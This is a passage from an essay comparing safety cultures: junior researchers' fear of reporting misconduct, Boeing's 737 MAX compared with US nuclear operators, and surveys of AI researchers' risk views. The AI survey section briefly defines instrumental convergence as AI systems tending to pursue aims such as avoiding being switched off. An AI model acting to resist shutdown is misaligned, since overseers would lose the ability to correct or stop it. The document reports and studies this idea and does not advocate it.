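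Seniority did not always protect people either. A female academic with a permanent post in the life sciences had doubts about a tool her team had developed, because a small study had raised concerns about its effect. A more senior professor wanted to promote it to practitioners as effective. When she began to explain her doubts to the event's sponsor on a conference call, the professor muted the line and told her not to say that, and she felt she had to withdraw.

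The numbers are small, with only about two dozen postdocs, and Horbach and colleagues do not claim that the percentages apply to universities generally. People who had reported something may also have been more eager to describe it. Professors may also see different kinds of cases. Respondents reported 85% of the fabrication they described but only about a third of the authorship disputes and a third of the selective reporting, so a group that saw more clear-cut fraud would report more often even if its members were no braver.

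Only researchers in permanent posts described negative consequences, and only 7% of them did. This may mean that juniors overestimate the danger, as structural biologists overestimate the harm of being scooped. But the juniors with the most to fear had mostly kept quiet, so nobody knows what would have happened to them if they had spoken up.

### Training, self-selection or fear?

There are three main explanations for why people at different career stages behave differently. Training may change what they value. People with different values may choose different jobs, or leave. Or juniors may care as much as anyone but have more to lose. The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things about the same people over time:

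| Explanation | Stated concern during training and early work | Conduct after getting a secure post |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes values | Falls, and by more than among similar people in other fields | Stays much the same |
| People select themselves into jobs | Stays steady in each person, but those who take different jobs already differed beforehand | Stays much the same |
| Juniors risk more | Stays steady, especially in anonymous surveys | They object and report more often |

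Cech's study is the best evidence that training matters, because it followed the same people over time and their answers changed. But the changes in personal values were modest, and without a comparison group the study cannot show that engineering courses caused them. Teaching experiments offer some support. Abdalla and colleagues describe work by Horton and others in which an ethics unit in a first-year computing course raised students' interest in ethics and their confidence in handling it. The scores dropped between semesters, and later units restored them. Teaching can apparently shift attitudes for a while, so neglecting ethics might shift them too.

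Self-selection is the least studied of the three. Cech found that students who saw their programme's emphasis on ethics decline tended to have higher social consciousness by the end of it, and suggested that they might later leave the profession. She left out people who had already switched to other subjects, who could show whether concern drives people away. Abdalla and colleagues know where their respondents applied but not where they ended up. A better study would measure students' concerns before they look for work and then follow everyone, including those who turn down offers or leave the field.

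Among working scientists, the evidence suggests that juniors report misconduct less often because reporting is riskier for them, rather than because their values differ. Scientists at different career stages profess similar norms but differ greatly in how often they report misconduct, and juniors themselves cite fear. The decisive test would follow the same researchers through promotion or from temporary to permanent contracts. If they began to report misconduct without any change in their stated values, that would show that fear had been holding them back. An experiment could also describe the same hazard to junior researchers and tell a randomly chosen group that they could report it anonymously or that their jobs were safe.

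Protecting people who object can work quickly if they already care about the public's welfare, but it will do much less if four years of training have persuaded them that this is someone else's job.

None of these studies can show a generation effect. Cech followed a single entering class, so she could not compare generations, and any change that affected all young Americans between 2003 and 2007 would look like an effect of the course. Horbach and colleagues surveyed people of different ages and ranks at one time, and their sample was too small to separate age from rank. Brooker says that late-career researchers may report fewer questionable practices because they face less pressure or because they belong to a different research culture.

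If the yearly surveys in California continue for long enough, researchers could use them to compare entering classes, though the problem Bell describes would remain. A sudden change in the rules would help more. If a university gave all its postdocs secure contracts in the same year and they began to report misconduct as often as professors do, their generation could hardly explain their earlier silence.

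## Boeing and the nuclear operators: safety culture with and without a rival

An engineer who objects to an aircraft or a reactor may damage her career, just as a scientist who reports misconduct may, but strangers may die if the engineer keeps quiet. Boeing and the companies that run American nuclear plants tell their engineers that safety comes first. Boeing competes with Airbus for most large airliner orders, but most nuclear operators were regional monopolies when they began policing one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, while no American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

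The two industries differ in who inspects them, who pays for accidents and what kind of work their engineers do, so competition may not be the only reason their safety cultures differ.

### How Airbus pushed Boeing into the 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the aircraft. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

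In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees the next month that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but that spring its head reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to say it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus jets, but it also promised to buy 100 737s with new engines, which Boeing had by then decided to offer after all. Boeing announced the new model in August with commitments for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

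Boeing was now behind Airbus. Airlines keep their aircraft for decades, so losing an order in 2011 could mean losing that airline's business for a generation.

### A training target that shaped the design

Boeing promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX without flight simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots off their routes. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

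This target mattered because the MAX did not fly exactly like its predecessor. Its larger engines and their placement made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

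An engineer who proposed something that pilots would have to practise was therefore putting a promise to customers at risk. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented several moments when a safety question met the targets for cost, schedule or training:

| Year | What came up | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose guidelines assume a response within 4 seconds |
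| 2013 | An engineer suggested a computed airspeed reading as a check on the normal one | Rejected it because of the cost and the risk of simulator training |
| 2013 | Staff discussed how to describe MCAS | Chose to present it as an addition to an existing system, since a "new function" might mean more certification work and training |
| 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Kept the single sensor |
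| 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS for low speeds | Within hours, asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the removal in 2016, but the FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The law also did not require Boeing to disclose the 2012 test. Most of these choices would have looked small to the people making them, and each protected a goal that everyone on the programme knew about.

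Managers also kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The programme's general manager called it an "excitement generator" and said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day".

Boeing rewarded employees for serving the same goals. It gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. It gave its technical pilots a service excellence award for their work on training that needed no simulator. If Ringelberg is right that awards show people what their peers admire, Boeing's engineers could see that the company valued keeping to the schedule and keeping pilot training short.

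### What Boeing's employees reported

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing still pays these authorised representatives.

In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed the representatives' unit, and more than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and four-fifths of those had done so more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

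Perceived pressure does not prove improper pressure, and the figures cover all of Boeing's airliner work, not just the MAX. Still, the people reporting pressure were responsible for refusing approval when necessary. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. Many evidently knew how but were afraid to, much like the junior researchers surveyed by Horbach and colleagues.

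Some representatives raised doubts inside the company. In 2016 one questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as happened in both crashes. Colleagues did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. So at least some engineers followed the norm of speaking up, but nobody with the power to delay the aircraft heard them.

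Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory near Seattle that built the MAX. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and jobs done out of sequence were endangering quality, and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended stopping the production line. When they met in July, Pierson said the armed forces would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired in August.

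The committee's staff found no evidence that the factory problems caused either crash. Pierson's story is good evidence of how managers treated a warning, but the fatal mistakes were in the design.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The captain's log entry did not mention this fix. The following day another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

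Neither Boeing nor the FAA told pilots straight away that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. This crash and the earlier one killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

One bad sensor could push the MAX into a dive, so its safety depended on everyone who maintained and flew it doing their job perfectly. Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and better records of the aircraft's previous flight might have saved the crew that crashed. But Boeing in effect accepted the weakness in its design when it redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator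 training for all MAX pilots.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Its report is partisan in that one party's staff wrote it, and its language is often heated, but its central evidence is Boeing's own emails, minutes and test results. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. That may well be true, but if so, the rules allowed an unsafe aircraft to be certified.

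### What managers said and what employees saw

After the crashes, Boeing set up a companywide safety management system, created the post of chief aerospace safety officer and trained its workforce in safety culture. Congress ordered an independent review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of documents, interviewed more than 250 people and visited six Boeing sites before finishing in February 2024. Its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

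The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. Many employees did not know what the company's safety programme was for, and some doubted that it would last. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. It had reorganised its certification unit so that managers had fewer ways to interfere with the FAA's representatives, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Some managers were also responsible for both investigating safety reports and deciding employees' salaries and promotions.

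Product safety was a small part of Boeing executives' annual bonuses in 2022. It made up a third of an operational score weighted at 15%, which comes to 5 points in a payout of 116, or about 4%. Executives had more reason to care about safety than that share suggests, because a crash would also hurt the company's finances. But crashes are rare and may come years after the decisions that caused them, while a late delivery affects the current year's results.

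In August 2023 Boeing also changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". A law passed after the crashes had directed the FAA to require a code of ethics making clear that safety is a manufacturer's highest priority. A slogan may have little effect, and the panel thought such wording would be hard to enforce. Schein would advise looking at what people take for granted, and the interviews reveal more about that than either version of the policy.

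In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

In July 2026 the FAA again relaxed its oversight of Boeing. *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026) reports that the agency decided Boeing had regained enough trust to certify its own planes. *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the company also paid that fine for a series of violations. The amount is roughly what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft if it had missed the training target.

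Boeing is now raising production. Its safety chief said in November that the company needs to stay close to factory workers so that difficult safety information keeps flowing (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). Boeing's unionised engineers were weighing trust as well as pay before a contract vote (Johnsson, *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms*, 2026).

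Later in November, the Department of Transportation's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) links the audit to the 2024 blowout. How managers act when they have to choose between a production target and a worker's objection will show more clearly whether Boeing's culture has changed.

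### How nuclear operators came to police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and showed the utilities that they had a common problem. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls the accident the industry's "first significant wake-up call", which exposed problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety.

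INPO starts by having people who know the work inspect each plant. It has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, so some of the inspectors may soon return to a control room at another plant. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, described the process in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). When reviewers find a serious gap, they record it and its causes, then work with the plant until the gap is closed. INPO also tells every operator about accidents and near misses at other operators' plants.

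INPO also relies on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO shows chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst in a closed session at a yearly conference. A chief executive who could dismiss an engineer's complaint finds it harder to ignore being ranked last in front of peers. INPO's board also consists of utility chief executives, who both receive the criticism and pay for it.

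Insurance premiums reinforce the ranking. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. The owner of a poorly run plant therefore pays more every year, even without an accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down, and this power matters because peer pressure sometimes fails. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner made thorough changes only after the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. William Reilly, who co-chaired the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, wanted a body like INPO for oil companies, but only if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

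### Hostages of each other

Companies rarely pay someone to criticise them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, explains why nuclear operators did. The public and politicians did not distinguish carefully between nuclear companies, so an accident at the worst plant could close even the best-run ones. Each operator's future therefore depended on how other companies' employees did their work. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and gives a chapter to the "industrial morality" that developed with it.

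Suppose that a badly run plant has a 1% chance each year of a serious accident, which would cost each of 50 other companies $200 million in shutdowns and new rules. Halving that risk would save each company an average of $1 million a year, or $50 million across all 50. If an inspection programme could do this for $20 million a year, it would be well worth the money if the companies shared the cost, but not if one company paid for it alone. This invented example shows why the operators needed a common body to which all of them contributed.

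Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from a reactor accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every US operator must help pay. The current limit is around $160 million per reactor, spread over several years, so a company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This shared liability strengthens a safety-first norm by giving each company a financial reason to care about the others' conduct, in addition to the social pressure of approval and blame.

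The law that makes nuclear operators share liability for an accident also caps the total. A company that causes an enormous accident would not pay for all of it, which weakens its own reason to be careful. Shared liability also cannot explain why the operators founded INPO. In 1979 each owed at most $5 million per reactor, and they were more afraid of losing the whole industry.

### Better performance and a near miss at Davis-Besse

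American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and have stayed near or above 90% for most of the years since. High output is some evidence of safety, because a plant that keeps breaking down cannot reach 90%, and sudden shutdowns strain the equipment. It isn't proof, since a reckless operator could raise output for a while by postponing repairs.

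More recent figures come from INPO itself. Place told Gallier that nearly 70% of the plants INPO follows are in the category that needs the least attention, and that INPO wants to raise that share to 90% by 2030. In 2020, INPO also set out to halve within ten years the number of events that could lead to something worse, and Place said the industry had beaten its target every year.

INPO's leaders, who are not neutral, have long credited self-regulation for the improvement. *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports that they did so when they spoke to the oil-spill commission. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the weaker plants. Nobody can say how much of the gain INPO produced, because no comparable group of American reactors went without it.

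In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a layer about a quarter of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. A breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, according to Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly.

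Even without a rival to race, Davis-Besse's managers put production ahead of safety, because an idle reactor costs its owner money every day. More than two decades of peer inspections had not stopped them.

The regulator had its own weaknesses. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a group that campaigns against government failures, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing at one or more plants, with at least 62 plants affected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with restoring a healthy culture at several troubled plants, but argues that the agency's own employees were at least as afraid to raise problems as workers at those plants had been. Both groups are professional critics, and the Union shares Lochbaum's perspective, so their reports are better evidence of specific failures than of the industry's overall record.

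### Does competition explain the difference?

Competition clearly put pressure on Boeing. The company was planning a new aircraft until American Airlines called. It then put new engines on an old one and promised that pilots would barely notice the difference. A monopoly would have had little reason to make that promise. Most nuclear operators, by contrast, had no rival in their territory, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work through electricity prices. They could share safety lessons with other utilities without losing customers to them.

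Several other differences could produce the same contrast:

| | Boeing in the 2010s | US nuclear operators after 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Designing and building new models | Running existing plants |
| Who checks it | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA | NRC inspectors stationed at the plants, and INPO teams |
| Who loses from another firm's accident | The rival may gain orders | Every operator |
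| Who pays for large damages | Boeing and its insurers | All operators, up to a limit |

Regulation is the most serious alternative to rivalry as an explanation. The MAX's problems reached passengers partly because Boeing paid the people checking the design. An INPO reviewer on loan from another utility, by contrast, does not risk their salary by criticising a plant. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff in 2020, 43% thought that the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Stronger independent checks might have made the MAX late instead of dangerous, even with the same competition from Airbus.

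Competition doesn't make accidents inevitable. Airbus was competing with Boeing too, and its A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes. The comparison is imperfect, because Airbus launched the A320neo before Boeing launched the MAX and so had less catching up to do. But airliners in general became much safer over the two decades before the MAX, even as manufacturers and airlines competed fiercely.

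Boeing's management also made choices that competition from Airbus did not force. Some former employees trace the decline to the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which financial goals displaced engineering ones. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Even with more money, Boeing could not have delivered a new aircraft as early as a re-engined 737, but it could easily have paid for a second sensor in the MCAS design and for simulator training.

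Liability explains less of the difference between Boeing and the nuclear operators. Boeing had every financial reason to avoid a crash, and the MAX was its best-selling aircraft until regulators grounded it. Its managers apparently failed to see the danger, and a larger penalty does not make people more careful if they believe the risk is tiny. Shared liability does, however, give more outsiders a reason to look for dangers.

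The maturity of the technology also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from those of the other factors. Nuclear operators ran much the same machines for decades and could learn from each mistake, while Boeing was adding new software to an aircraft. But the 737 itself was not new. It had entered service in 1968, and its age was part of the trouble, because Boeing's promise to airlines depended on the new model resembling the old one.

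The best test of whether competition by itself erodes safety comes from within the nuclear industry. Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with ones that had not changed hands and found that safety improved after the sales, while output rose.

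The new owners still had the NRC, INPO and the shared debt, so the result doesn't show that competition is harmless without them. They were also not in a race. Electricity is the same whoever makes it, and a company that stops a reactor for repairs loses a few weeks' income rather than the market. Boeing stood to lose a large customer for decades if it arrived late. The size of the potential loss seems to strain a safety-first norm more than the existence of a rival does. This fits Hill and Stein's model, in which the size of the runner-up's share makes a difference.

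Companies that share a fate may still be reluctant to cooperate on safety when they have secrets to protect. The oil-spill commission saw the same dependence among drillers, writing that the industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". But the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* predicted that operators would worry about exposing proprietary information if they opened their rigs to one another.

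Nuclear power now faces this difficulty too. New companies backed by investors are competing to build the first of a generation of smaller reactors, and they want to keep their designs private. Some have joined INPO's programme for suppliers, but Place told Gallier that INPO has had little communication with others, many of them developers of the smallest reactors. INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that it can at least talk to some of them. These developers would suffer from one another's accidents, as the old utilities did, but they could also gain by finishing first.

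## AI researchers: what they worry about and what their field rewards

Engineers at Boeing and at nuclear plants know they are trying to prevent a crash or a meltdown. AI researchers disagree about which harms deserve their attention, with concerns ranging from faked videos to human extinction. In surveys, most say safety research should have a higher priority, but far fewer want AI to progress more slowly. Their field still seems to give most of its recognition to technical performance.

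### Who answered the surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger group's forecasts of AI's progress and effects. The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which invited almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a much smaller survey that tested how well researchers knew the ideas behind safety research.

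| Survey | When people answered | Whom it covered | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at two leading conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at five leading conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints posted since 2020 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
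| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus some doctoral students and safety researchers | 111 | About 10% |

The 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 answers analyzed come from 4.3%. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 each and Zhang and colleagues ran a lottery for gift cards, but O'Donovan and colleagues offered nothing, so their survey may have attracted people with more to say about the subject.

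AI has advanced a great deal since the summer of 2024, so these surveys cannot show what researchers think at the end of 2026. A newer survey, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), covers a much narrower group of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a 2026 conference. Its questions were mostly about research methods.

### Many want more safety research, but fewer want slower progress

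In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of the researchers asked wanted AI safety research to have more priority, and only 5% wanted it to have less. The question went to 284 people, about half of the sample. It defined safety research broadly, as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and few researchers would object to those goals.

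Grace and colleagues defined safety research more narrowly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Across three surveys that used this wording, the share of respondents who wanted such research given more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Almost all the rise came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so public excitement about chatbots can't be the main cause.

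The rise doesn't prove that individual researchers changed their minds. Respondents had typically worked in their area for about five years, so many who answered in 2023 were not in the field in 2016. News and new results may have made everyone more concerned, but newcomers may also have been more concerned than their predecessors from the start.

Wanting more safety research costs a respondent nothing, whereas a safety-first norm requires people to accept delay. Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 2023 when they asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future:

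| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so choosing a slower rate did not mean losing ground to a rival. Structural biologists hurry partly because they can't trust their rivals to wait. Even with that problem removed, only about a third of AI researchers preferred to slow down. An agreement to slow AI would therefore face opposition from researchers who want faster progress, even if every laboratory trusted the others to comply.

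Support for caution also seems to depend on who would impose it. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about systems that might one day perceive and feel. Of these researchers, 68% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, but only 41% favoured immediate government regulation of such systems, while 40% opposed it. The topic is unusual and the question about safeguards did not specify the risks, so opinions on more familiar hazards could differ. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of AI researchers thought that the makers of an AI system should be responsible for its effects once people use it.

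### A 5% risk of extinction and a 3% top worry

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction), and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. When asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

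O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, defined in the study as advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use was the most common worry (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

Both results can be true of the same people, just as a homeowner may think there is a 5% chance of a serious fire and still worry most about the mortgage. Grace and colleagues' respondents also worried about nearer problems. When asked about the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

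O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters and that small changes in wording can change answers a lot. In one earlier study, members of the public gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Grace and colleagues argue that people who know the technology can still make useful guesses, and that averaging many noisy guesses can give a fairly accurate result. Their respondents gave similar answers to several differently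 worded questions about extinction. Few were enthusiasts, since only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

The 3% figure is also imperfect, because it depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4%), "disempowerment" (1%), "advanced AI" (2%) and unspecified fears about safety (2%) separately from existential risk. One answer under "safety" was that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can). All five categories add up to about 12%, though the true total may be a little lower because an answer could fall into more than one category.

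The two questions are useful for different purposes. A government deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely disaster needs at least a rough estimate of its probability. Someone who wants to know which problems researchers are likely to raise with their colleagues learns more from the question about their main worry. The 5% is not a measured risk, and the 3% does not mean that the other 97% think extinction is impossible. Asking the same people both questions would show how many people who put the risk at 10% worry more about something else.

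### Seniority makes little difference

If concern about AI were mainly a young researcher's view, it should fall sharply with seniority. Grace and colleagues found only small differences in the share who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
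| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

The groups overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000. Fame makes almost no difference to how worried researchers are. Those who have spent longer in their field are somewhat less worried, but nearly half of those with twenty years' experience still gave a 5% chance or more. As Bell's work on age and generation implies, we can't tell from one survey whether people worry less as they gain experience or whether those who entered the field earlier always worried less.

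Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author, which would put their response rate at roughly 10%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2019. Their respondents had an average h-index (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) of 14, compared with 20 for people who did not respond. A third of the respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the non-respondents. The low participation of highly cited researchers probably doesn't distort the averages much if their views are as close to everyone else's as the table suggests. But it leaves less evidence about the people whose approval matters most to a young researcher's career.

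### Employers and gender

Researchers in industry also took part less often in 2023. Those who took part gave the same median probability of extinction as academics, 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues found larger differences in everyday worries. People in companies were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) and almost never mentioned the environment. They were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Working for a company might make people less worried, or less worried people might choose to work there. "Industry" covers everything from small start-ups to banks, so these figures are a poor guide to opinion at frontier AI companies.

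Gender made a clearer difference in some answers. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, men rated the priority of safety research about half a point lower than other respondents did on a five-point scale, after adjustment for where respondents had studied and worked. Men also thought it less important for companies and governments to manage a range of problems, from hiring bias to cyber attacks. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

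In Grace and colleagues' survey, however, women generally gave lower probabilities than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Women were also less likely to respond, and about nine in ten conference authors in the field are men. A field with a more even mix of men and women might therefore put more emphasis on problems such as bias without becoming more worried about extinction.

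### Are sceptics simply unfamiliar with safety research?

Field suggests that researchers also disagree because many of them have never studied the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, while no respondent was that unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off.

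The respondents who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of other respondents. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

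The evidence that reading about safety makes researchers more worried is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Worry may instead lead people to read about safety. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher. This group knew the vocabulary and was much more worried than the rest, which would produce some correlation even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

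Field also ran a small experiment, randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted only slightly, and Field could not establish that the warnings had any effect. The readings took only a few minutes, so longer exposure might do more, but a safety campaign that relied on explaining terms to sceptics could easily disappoint.

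Many researchers hold mixed views. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, just as an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying and still want thorough inspections.

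### Refusing to work on autonomous weapons

The clearest sign of a professional norm in these surveys is opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire at targets on their own once a person has activated them. Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed *other* researchers working on these weapons, which comes closer to measuring a norm than asking what respondents would do themselves. In 2019, 58% were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics software, so researchers were objecting to particular uses rather than to all military work.

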